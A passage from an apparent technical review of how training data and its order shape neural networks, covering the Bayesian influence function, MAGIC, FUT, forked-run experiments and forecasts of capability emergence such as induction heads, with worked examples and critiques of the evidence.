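If two examples' losses tend to rise and fall together across nearby settings, their covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so giving more weight to one example lowers the loss on the other. In the example with A and B, the distribution without the $\gamma$ term is a bell curve centred on 2 with a variance of ½. The covariance between A's loss and $\theta$ is also ½, so the BIF is −½, the same as the classical result.

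To estimate the BIF, researchers vary the parameters in random steps near the checkpoint, as they do for the local learning coefficient. They record the losses on the training and test examples at each step, then calculate the covariances. This works at any checkpoint, even for examples the model hasn't trained on yet, in which case the BIF measures the effect of introducing them. For a language model, the recorded losses also give the influence between every pair of tokens without extra computation.

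Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula, by retraining a small image classifier on random subsets of its data. The two methods predicted the results about equally well, but the BIF did worse than EK-FAC when the team fine-tuned a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. They think this is because nearby settings are hard to sample in language models. EK-FAC was about five times faster for the image classifier. For the largest Pythia models, the BIF was about 100 times faster at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 test prompts, but the team did not retrain models of that size to check its accuracy.

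### Influence during a transition

Lee and colleagues used the BIF to predict what should happen when a model switches from one solution to another. Suppose the distribution of parameter settings is split between two phases, an old solution $U$ and a new one $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. Let $\mu_{i,U}$ be example $i$'s average loss in the old phase. The total covariance is the average covariance within the phases plus the covariance between their average losses:

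$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U \mathrm{Cov}_U + \pi_V \mathrm{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U \pi_V\, (\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}} .$$

The between-phase term depends on $d_i = \mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V}$, the difference between example $i$'s average losses in the two phases. Example $i$'s overall average loss is $\pi_U \mu_{i,U} + \pi_V \mu_{i,V}$, so its average loss is $\pi_V d_i$ above this in phase $U$ and $\pi_U d_i$ below it in phase $V$. Multiplying the deviations of examples $i$ and $j$ and averaging over the phases gives $\pi_U \pi_V^2 d_i d_j + \pi_V \pi_U^2 d_i d_j$, which simplifies to $\pi_U \pi_V d_i d_j$ because $\pi_U + \pi_V = 1$.

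If one example's average loss falls from 2 to 1 when the model changes phase, and another's falls from 3 to 1, the differences are 1 and 2. Their product is 2, so the between-phase covariance is $2\pi_U\pi_V$.

| Probability of the old phase | Probability of the new phase | Between-phase covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.18 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

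The between-phase term is largest when the phases are equally likely, and it disappears once the switch is complete. It is also larger for examples whose losses differ more between the phases, so a peak in influence could help researchers identify what the model is learning. But the total influence may not peak if the within-phase terms change in the opposite direction.

The sign can change too. Suppose the covariance within each phase is −0.3, so giving one example more weight raises the other's loss. When the phases are equally likely, the total covariance is $-0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2$, and the extra weight temporarily lowers the other's loss. At a 10 to 90 split, the total is −0.12, and the extra weight raises the loss again. The change of sign can last if the covariance is positive in the old phase and negative in the new one.

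### When "dog" helps and hurts "sparrow"

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a small network that learned the features of four plants and four animals (mammals and birds). The network had two layers and no nonlinear functions, so its learning curve can be calculated mathematically. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species such as dogs and cats.

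Giving "dog" more weight helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, because dogs and sparrows share the features of animals. The extra weight hurt learning "sparrow" once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Suppose that at this point the network gives all four animals a score of 0.5 for having fur, the average of 1 for each of the two mammals and 0 for each of the two birds. Counting "dog" twice raises the average to 0.6, further from the correct score of 0 for a sparrow.

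The team checked the BIF by retraining the network without "dog" in the data and comparing the loss on "sparrow" with that of the original run at each point in training. The difference followed a similar pattern to the BIF, as did a formula the team derived from the network's learning dynamics. However, for the published BIF curve, the team used the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results, so the close match partly reflects this choice.

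In another test, they removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run, and measured how the loss on "cat" changed during those 100 epochs. Removing "dog" raised the loss most around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most around epoch 6,000, matching the peaks in the BIF. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier, as expected for a broader distinction.

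These removals are good evidence that the same example has different effects at different times. They don't show how much each period mattered for the finished network, because the team measured the loss only while "dog" was missing. Every update also used all eight examples, so the experiment tested when an example had influence but didn't test the effect of data order.

### Tokens with different roles in text

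Lee and colleagues then measured influence between tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, using 600 sequences of 55 tokens each. They sorted the tokens into six classes that could overlap: left delimiters such as opening brackets, right delimiters, formatting such as line breaks, parts of words, word endings, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it and the token before it appeared as the same pair earlier in the text. They averaged the influence between each pair of classes at many checkpoints.

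Very early in training, examples of left delimiters improved the model's predictions of right delimiters, and vice versa. They soon began to make those predictions worse as the model learned to tell the two apart. In a finer analysis, examples of opening and closing brackets of the same type could improve predictions of each other later in training. This happened for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses.

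Induction tokens began to help each other more around step 128, and the effect grew until about step 30,000, then weakened. Lee and colleagues connect this to the development of the induction circuit that Tigges and colleagues tracked in Pythia. But step 128 comes after only about 270 million training tokens, whereas the models Olsson and colleagues studied formed induction heads after billions, so the early change may reflect a simpler response to repeated text.

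A more controlled experiment provides better evidence. The team trained a new model of the same size, saved it every 100 steps, and tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply just after the induction heads began to form, while the influence between the unrepeated halves stayed low. No two sequences shared any tokens, so the rise probably came from a general ability to copy repeated text. The rise came slightly after the standard test first detected induction heads, so here it would not have given an earlier warning.

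The team also tested whether timing mattered. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and in each run they made induction tokens count four times as much during a different 500-step window.

| When induction tokens counted more | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Never | They formed around step 7,000 |
| Steps 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | They formed later or failed to become stable |
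| Steps 2,000–2,500 | They formed at about the usual time |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | They formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

The BIF of the unmodified run fitted this pattern, with induction tokens helping each other more strongly in the later windows, when the extra weight sped up learning. Because the runs differed only in the timing of the extra weight, they provide strong causal evidence that timing matters, at least for this starting point and data order. The multiplying effect that Singh and colleagues found could explain why extra weight achieves little before the mechanism's other parts exist, but not why it did harm.

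### From the Bayesian picture to real optimisers

Lee and colleagues, like Hoogland and colleagues, acknowledge a gap between their Bayesian theory and ordinary training. A Bayesian distribution can be split between two solutions, but a network in training has only one set of parameters at a time. The sampler also stays close to the checkpoint, so it can detect the between-phase term only if both solutions are nearby. A peak in the measured BIF therefore doesn't prove that two phases were competing.

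Ordinary gradient descent can produce the same peak without a distribution of models. Suppose a test example's loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 between steps 5,000 and 6,000, and giving a training example more weight makes the fall happen 100 steps sooner. The loss is then 0.1 lower during most of the fall, but no different long before or after it. The formula for the animal network also comes from gradient descent dynamics, and it gives similar peaks. The predictions about peaks and sign changes are therefore better supported than the two-phase explanation.

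The BIF also depends only on the current parameters, so it doesn't account for the optimiser's stored momentum, which Ruscio and colleagues found can change what a model forgets. The BIF is a good way to find periods when an example may matter, because it needs only one checkpoint at a time. Measuring an example's effect in the actual run requires tracking the parameter updates.

### MAGIC: differentiating through the actual run

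*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a method for measuring how each training example affects the finished model's output. The method fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, and varies only how much each example counts (its weight). The final output is then an exact function of these weights. MAGIC calculates the slope of this function with respect to every weight, assuming that training responds smoothly to changes in them.

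The calculation works backwards from the end of training. At each update, it computes how the examples in the batch affected the final output, and how that output depended on the state of the model and optimiser before the update. In the small model trained on A and then B, the second update keeps half of any earlier change in $\theta$, because it moves $\theta$ halfway to 3. A's update raised $\theta$ by 0.5, so its influence is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which is the same as the effect of including A in the table above.

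MAGIC estimates the effect of removing several examples by adding up their influences, which ignores interactions between them. B's influence in the same run is 1.25, so MAGIC predicts that removing both examples would lower $\theta$ from 1.75 to 0.25. In fact, $\theta$ would stay at 0 if the model were trained without them.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by retraining models without random subsets of their data and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar tests over several seeds. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, where 1 is perfect.

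| Test | 1% of data removed | 5% of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.96 | |
| Fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.97 | |
| Image classifier, ten seeds (Chen and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning a language model with 92 million parameters, four seeds (Chen and colleagues) | 0.995 | 0.996 |

In the original experiments, EK-FAC and TRAK reached at most about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for the large language model. This comparison favours MAGIC because the test kept the original run's random choices, while the older methods estimate the average effect over many possible runs.

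The main drawback is that explaining one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining 1,000 separately would take the computation of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by explaining weighted combinations of test examples and using the results to estimate each example's scores. With 50 backward calculations for 500 test examples, the correlation after removing 1% of the data fell from 0.91 to 0.34 for the image classifier and from 0.995 to 0.39 for the language model. With 100 calculations, it was 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model.

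Many standard training procedures don't respond smoothly enough for MAGIC, so researchers may have to modify them. One simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the earliest data. A high MAGIC score also means something different from a peak in the BIF. An example could speed up learning around step 3,000 but barely affect the final model, because the model would have learned the same thing later without it.

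*GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to guide the collection of demonstrations for imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded behaviour. However, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that influenced a model most may not be the best ones to show it next.

### Estimating the effect of a different order

Testing every possible order of the training data is impossible, since even ten batches have more than 3.6 million orders. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, estimate the results of new orders from a single reference run. Their method, FUT, saves the parameters $\theta_t$ before every update of that run. It then calculates what update each batch $B$ would have caused at every one of these points, and how that update would change if the parameters were slightly different.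 If $\gamma_t$ are the parameters under the new order, the next update is approximately

$$\gamma_{t+1} - \gamma_t \approx -\eta\,\big[\Gamma(\theta_t, B) + \nabla_\theta \Gamma(\theta_t, B)\,(\gamma_t - \theta_t)\big],$$

where $\Gamma$ is the optimiser's update before multiplying by the learning rate $\eta$.

For the small model, we can use the run with A first as a reference to estimate the result of putting B first. B's update takes $\theta$ from 0 to 1.5. In the reference run, $\theta$ was 0.5 after the first step, and another update on A would have raised it by 0.25. Starting 1 higher changes A's update by −0.5, so A instead lowers $\theta$ by 0.25, to 1.25. This estimate is exact because the losses are quadratic. In a real network, the error can grow as the new run moves away from the reference run.

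Yang and colleagues tested FUT on a language model with 636 million parameters, dividing the training data into 8 to 256 batches. For each number of batches, they compared the estimated and actual performance of ten random batch orders. The average error was 20% to 59% lower than that of a random guess between the best and worst actual results. A random guess is a weak baseline. If the results are spread evenly over that range, always guessing the middle would reduce the error by 25%, which is more than FUT did in some cases.

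FUT was more useful for choosing the order of training batches. With 256 batches, the best order it found gave a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order and 1.365 for the best of three other ordering methods. In a test with eight batches, the model remembered later batches better, both in the estimates and in actual retraining.

FUT was up to 133 times faster per order than retraining, but only when comparing many orders. The preparation requires a calculation for every pair of batch and saved model, or 65,536 calculations for 256 batches. A Pythia run, with 143,000 updates, would need about 20 billion calculations. FUT is therefore practical for arranging a few hundred large blocks of data, but not for finding the effect of moving one example in a full pretraining run. Public training runs offer another way to study order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence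 Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses Pythia runs that vary only the data order or only the starting parameters to examine the two effects separately.

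## Testing whether the explanation is right

Methods can give different explanations of the same change, so researchers need ways to find out which are wrong. The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What passing shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to the change | The arithmetic is right and nothing is missing from the total | The size of every share |
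| Reversing the change reverses the shares | The result doesn't depend on which state comes first | The path, the baseline or the list of causes |
| Removing the named cause removes the change | The cause mattered in the case tested | The account of how it worked |
| The account holds for other seeds and nearby checkpoints | The result isn't an accident of one run or one saved copy | The direction of cause and effect |
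| The account predicts a change nobody has seen yet | Nobody fitted the account to the outcome | The reason the prediction succeeded |

The order is only a guide, because an account can pass a later test and fail an earlier one.

### Adding up and reversing

Checking that the shares add up to the total change can expose an error, but it can't show that the division is right. In the pay example, four paths divided the same rise in four different ways, and all four divisions added up. With 100 causes, someone could choose 99 shares at random, give the last cause whatever is left, and still pass. If the total is wrong, a cause is missing, the baselines don't match or there is a numerical error.

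The reversal test swaps the old and new states and runs the method again. Each share should keep its size and change its sign. A rule that changes the hours first and then the rate fails this test. From (1, 2) to (3, 4), it gives the hours a share of 4 and the rate a share of 6. On the way back, it gives them −8 and −2, because it goes through (1, 4) instead of (3, 2). The straight line passes the test, with shares of 6 for the hours and 4 for the rate in one direction and −6 and −4 in the other.

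Some bad explanations also pass the test. The path through a rate of 10 gives credits of 20 and −10. If the calculation retraces that path, it gives −20 and 10, so it passes. Subtracting one zero-baseline explanation from another also passes, even when the result gives credit to a feature that didn't change.

### Forked runs

Researchers can test an explanation by removing the cause it names and checking how the model responds. In a monitoring model, they replace the highest-scoring readings, though the tests of SWING suggest that the result depends on the replacement values. To test a cause in training, they have to change the training.

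The usual design is a forked-run experiment, in which several runs continue from one checkpoint and differ in one factor.

1. Choose a checkpoint and restore everything that affects the next update, including the optimiser's stored averages and the learning rate schedule.
2. Continue training several control copies that differ only in random noise, such as the order of the data.
3. Continue several other copies with one factor changed, for example without a certain kind of text.
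4. Train all the copies to the same point and measure the same outcome.
5. Compare the difference between the two groups with the differences among the controls.
6. Repeat from earlier and later checkpoints to find out when the factor matters.

Suppose three control copies reach accuracies of 70%, 74% and 78%. If a single copy trained without the text scored 71%, that would be no evidence that the text mattered, but three such copies scoring 50%, 52% and 55% would be good evidence.

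Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to find out when random noise stops affecting which solution a run reaches. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then mixed the two sets of final parameters in 30 proportions and measured the error of each mixture:

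$$\text{barrier} = \text{highest error along the line} - \text{average error of the two copies}.$$

If the copies have errors of 8% and 10% and the worst mixture has an error of 40%, the barrier is 31 percentage points. The team considered a network stable once the barrier was below 2 points.

| Network | Images | Share of training completed when it became stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
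| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 20% |

Copies that fork later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain a lower barrier between them. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the fork, and the results were indistinguishable from those with shorter runs. Two networks with a low barrier between them can still disagree on some examples, so a researcher explaining one prediction should compare both networks' predictions on that example.

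Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise by training both copies on the same data in the same order. The only difference was a small disturbance to one copy's parameters at the fork. At the start of training, changing a single weight could lead an image classifier to a different solution, but small disturbances had much less effect after just 0.5% of training. Almost any change can therefore alter the outcome of a very early fork, which makes the control copies essential. More training does not always bring stability, however. On two language tasks, the barriers were highest when the copies started from the final checkpoint of MultiBERT's pretraining.

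Changing the training data for a limited time can show when in training that data matters. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred photographs for different lengths of time, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal level. These runs varied the amount of blurred training as well as its timing, so the researchers also fixed the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began much later.

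Training temporarily on upside-down images or shuffled labels did no lasting damage, so interruption alone doesn't explain the damage that blur caused. Removing the blur did not repair the network, which shows that undoing a cause is not always a fair test of its effect on training.

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extended the design to a network with two image inputs. Blurring one input early in training permanently reduced the network's use of it, even after both inputs were sharp. Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to a single training example when they briefly removed "dog".

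### Suppressing a proposed mechanism

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested a mechanism by interfering with its formation. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads learn to connect grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. BERT's loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. This syntactic attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of that fall, and accuracy on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, began to rise sharply later in it.

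The timing suggests that the attention structure supports grammar, but across seeds, models with more of the structure were not better at the task. Removing the heads from a finished model wouldn't show whether the structure matters for grammar. As Chen and colleagues point out, even a useless remnant of early training may be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage.

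They therefore added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j\ \text{related}} \gamma(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically related words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Loss on missing words | Grammar accuracy | Score on GLUE, a set of language tasks |
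|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppression reduced grammar accuracy, but it also made the model worse in general, which could have caused the reduction. The models in the third row make this less likely, because they had an even higher loss but kept their grammar accuracy. This is good evidence that the structure helps with grammar in particular.

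Chen and colleagues' further claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities is too strong. Guessing would score 50%, so the suppressed models kept 17 of the normal models' 24 points above chance. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

The timing of the suppression also mattered. Stopping it around step 6,000, when the suppressed models abruptly developed an alternative strategy, produced the worst models. After longer suppression, the usual spike in syntactic attention never came. Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, perhaps because the alternative strategy had time to develop. But the team picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss, which biases the comparison in its favour, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

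Suppressing a mechanism tests whether a model needs it. Olsson and colleagues used smeared keys to make a mechanism easier to form, and Eichin and colleagues transplanted layers to supply one ready-made. Both tested whether the change was enough to make the ability appear sooner.

### Other seeds and nearby checkpoints

An explanation has to hold for other seeds only if it is about a training recipe rather than one particular run. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each run as noise, and that they should make this choice deliberately.

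Researchers in this area often use three training runs with different seeds, which is a weak test of an explanation. If an explanation holds for a fraction $q$ of runs, it will fit all $n$ tested runs with probability $q^n$. An explanation that holds for only half of runs would therefore fit three out of three with probability 1/8, and ten out of ten with probability about 1/1000.

An explanation can also depend on which checkpoints someone saved. Suppose a model's output is the product of two parameters, which move from (1, 2) to (3, 2) and then to (3, 4). With only the first and last checkpoints, attribution along a straight line between them assigns 6 of the output's rise of 10 to the first parameter and 4 to the second. With the middle checkpoint included, the shares become 4 and 6. Both pairs add up to 10, so the completeness test would not reveal the problem. Researchers can check for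 it by adding checkpoints until the shares stop changing.

### Predicting a change before it happens

According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective. Researchers usually choose the measure after studying the finished mechanism, as they did with the progress measures for grokking. This makes it easy to pick a measure that happens to rise at the right time. Retrospective studies also tend to leave out runs in which the ability never appeared, so nobody knows how often the measure would have given a false warning.

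Researchers began to test forecasts more strictly in 2025. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the batch size, context length and amount of repetition in the text to predict when induction heads form. Predictions based only on the training setup are the same for every seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set out to predict the differences between seeds.

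Howe trained 30 small transformers with the same settings, and they learned to continue repeated sequences at different times between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe used the formation of the previous-token head, which induction heads rely on, as a warning that a model was about to learn this. The warning came a median of 975 steps before the ability, and the models gained the ability in almost exactly the order of their warnings. A rule based on the training loss matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so a high correlation isn't enough to make a signal a useful warning.

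Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This prediction was correct for all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and for nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

The rule failed when Howe attacked it deliberately. In a language where information about the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten runs that had been blocked from learning induction. (Blocked runs had no repeated text to learn from, or too few layers.) Requiring an early improvement in behaviour at the same time as the internal signal eliminated these false alarms. Halving the learning rate also more than doubled the delay after the alarm, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one:

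$$1.11\, t_{\text{alarm}} \le t_{\text{ability}} \le 1.36\, t_{\text{alarm}} .$$

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the forecast is that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In a further test at a new learning rate, all five runs fell within the forecast range. This is strong evidence that researchers can forecast one well-understood ability in small models. It doesn't explain why the delay is proportional, and most abilities have no known precursor to monitor.

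Other proposed early-warning signals need similar tests. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a threshold for forecasting grokking that varied by less than 3% across five seeds. Howe also tried a spectral signal on grokking, and it initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In new runs it raised false alarms and turned out to be mostly detecting the experimenter's intervention.

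Simple baselines can expose a weak forecast. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained image classifiers on digits with a coloured pixel that revealed the answer, then tried to predict, from the training data alone, whether accuracy on images without the pixel would start to lag within 200 steps. The predictor was right 71% to 74% of the time on new runs, compared with 50% for guessing, and knowing only the training step did no better than guessing. Its accuracy fell to 58% on a different network design, so it had partly learned patterns specific to one architecture.

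A failed prediction is informative only if the experiment could have detected a success. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, measured how copies of a checkpoint responded to 100 updates on a new task. Before interpreting the results, they checked whether this measurement could detect a known change to the network, and improved it when the first version failed. They had decided in advance to require a 10% improvement from adding the training history to measurements of the current checkpoint, but adding it made the predictions 21% worse. With only six test histories, the study rules out a large benefit but not a small one. In a separate experiment, history predicted a run's final error better than the current validation error did early in training, but this advantage had disappeared by epoch 48.

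### Forecasts without explanations

Biderman and colleagues see three abilities as signs of progress towards understanding training: predicting its results, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing training for chosen properties. They consider these abilities necessary for a scientific theory but not sufficient, because someone could fit a curve to past runs or search through many recipes without knowing why the curve fits or why a recipe works.

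In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used TabPFN to predict the loss of training runs from records of other runs. TabPFN is a general-purpose model for predicting missing values in tables, and it had learned from artificial tables, not from theories of neural networks.

TabPFN's forecast for the Marin Hero Run, a public language model with 535 billion parameters, was frozen on 25 August 2026. It was based on data from four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. Over the next 14 checkpoints, up to 14.61% of training, the forecast's average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for the project's own scaling law, a formula fitted to the smaller runs.

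TabPFN used early observations from the large run, but the scaling law had no data from that run, so the comparison isn't equal. Without those observations, TabPFN's error was 0.0788, worse than the law's. Li and Liu also settled the scoring rules after the first two of the 14 results had arrived. But they had fixed their predictions in advance, and the predictions were accurate.

The forecast doesn't show which examples lowered the loss, which parameters changed or what mechanism formed. In another test, removing the names of the data recipes made TabPFN's errors nearly eight times as large. The names helped it predict, but this doesn't explain how the data affected the models. TabPFN could also choose good training settings from a list of candidates, a limited form of design by search. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) predicted final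 accuracy across 23,788 runs, and most of the predictive power was available after one epoch.

Such forecasts can save compute, but a stronger test of an explanation is to predict the result of an intervention that past runs don't contain. If induction requires repeated text, removing the repetition should prevent induction even when the previous-token head still forms. A curve fitted only to successful runs would provide no basis for this prediction, which Howe's blocked runs confirmed.

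Work on intervention and design is less advanced. Barez and colleagues found no published system that monitors a large run, intervenes when a measure leaves its acceptable range, and checks that the problem has not returned. The closest example of design they describe is work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. This supports the claim that training on the filtered text causes models to acquire that knowledge, but it doesn't show how they learn it.

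### Signs that an explanation has failed

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| A feature that didn't change receives credit for the change | Integrate directly from the old input to the new one |
| The shares depend on the spacing of the checkpoints | Add checkpoints until the shares settle |
| The account fits one seed | Repeat with new seeds and report how many it fits |
| Removing the named cause has no effect | Remove possible substitutes as well, and confirm that the test can detect a known cause |
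| The ranking depends on how researchers remove a reading | Try several replacement values |
| A changed run differs from a single control run | Add control runs to measure the effect of noise |
| A warning precedes the ability in every successful run | Count false alarms in runs where the ability cannot form |
| A signal predicts well on one dataset only | Compare it with simpler predictors on harder data. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026), network depth alone did somewhat better on one dataset, and the signal weakened on harder ones |
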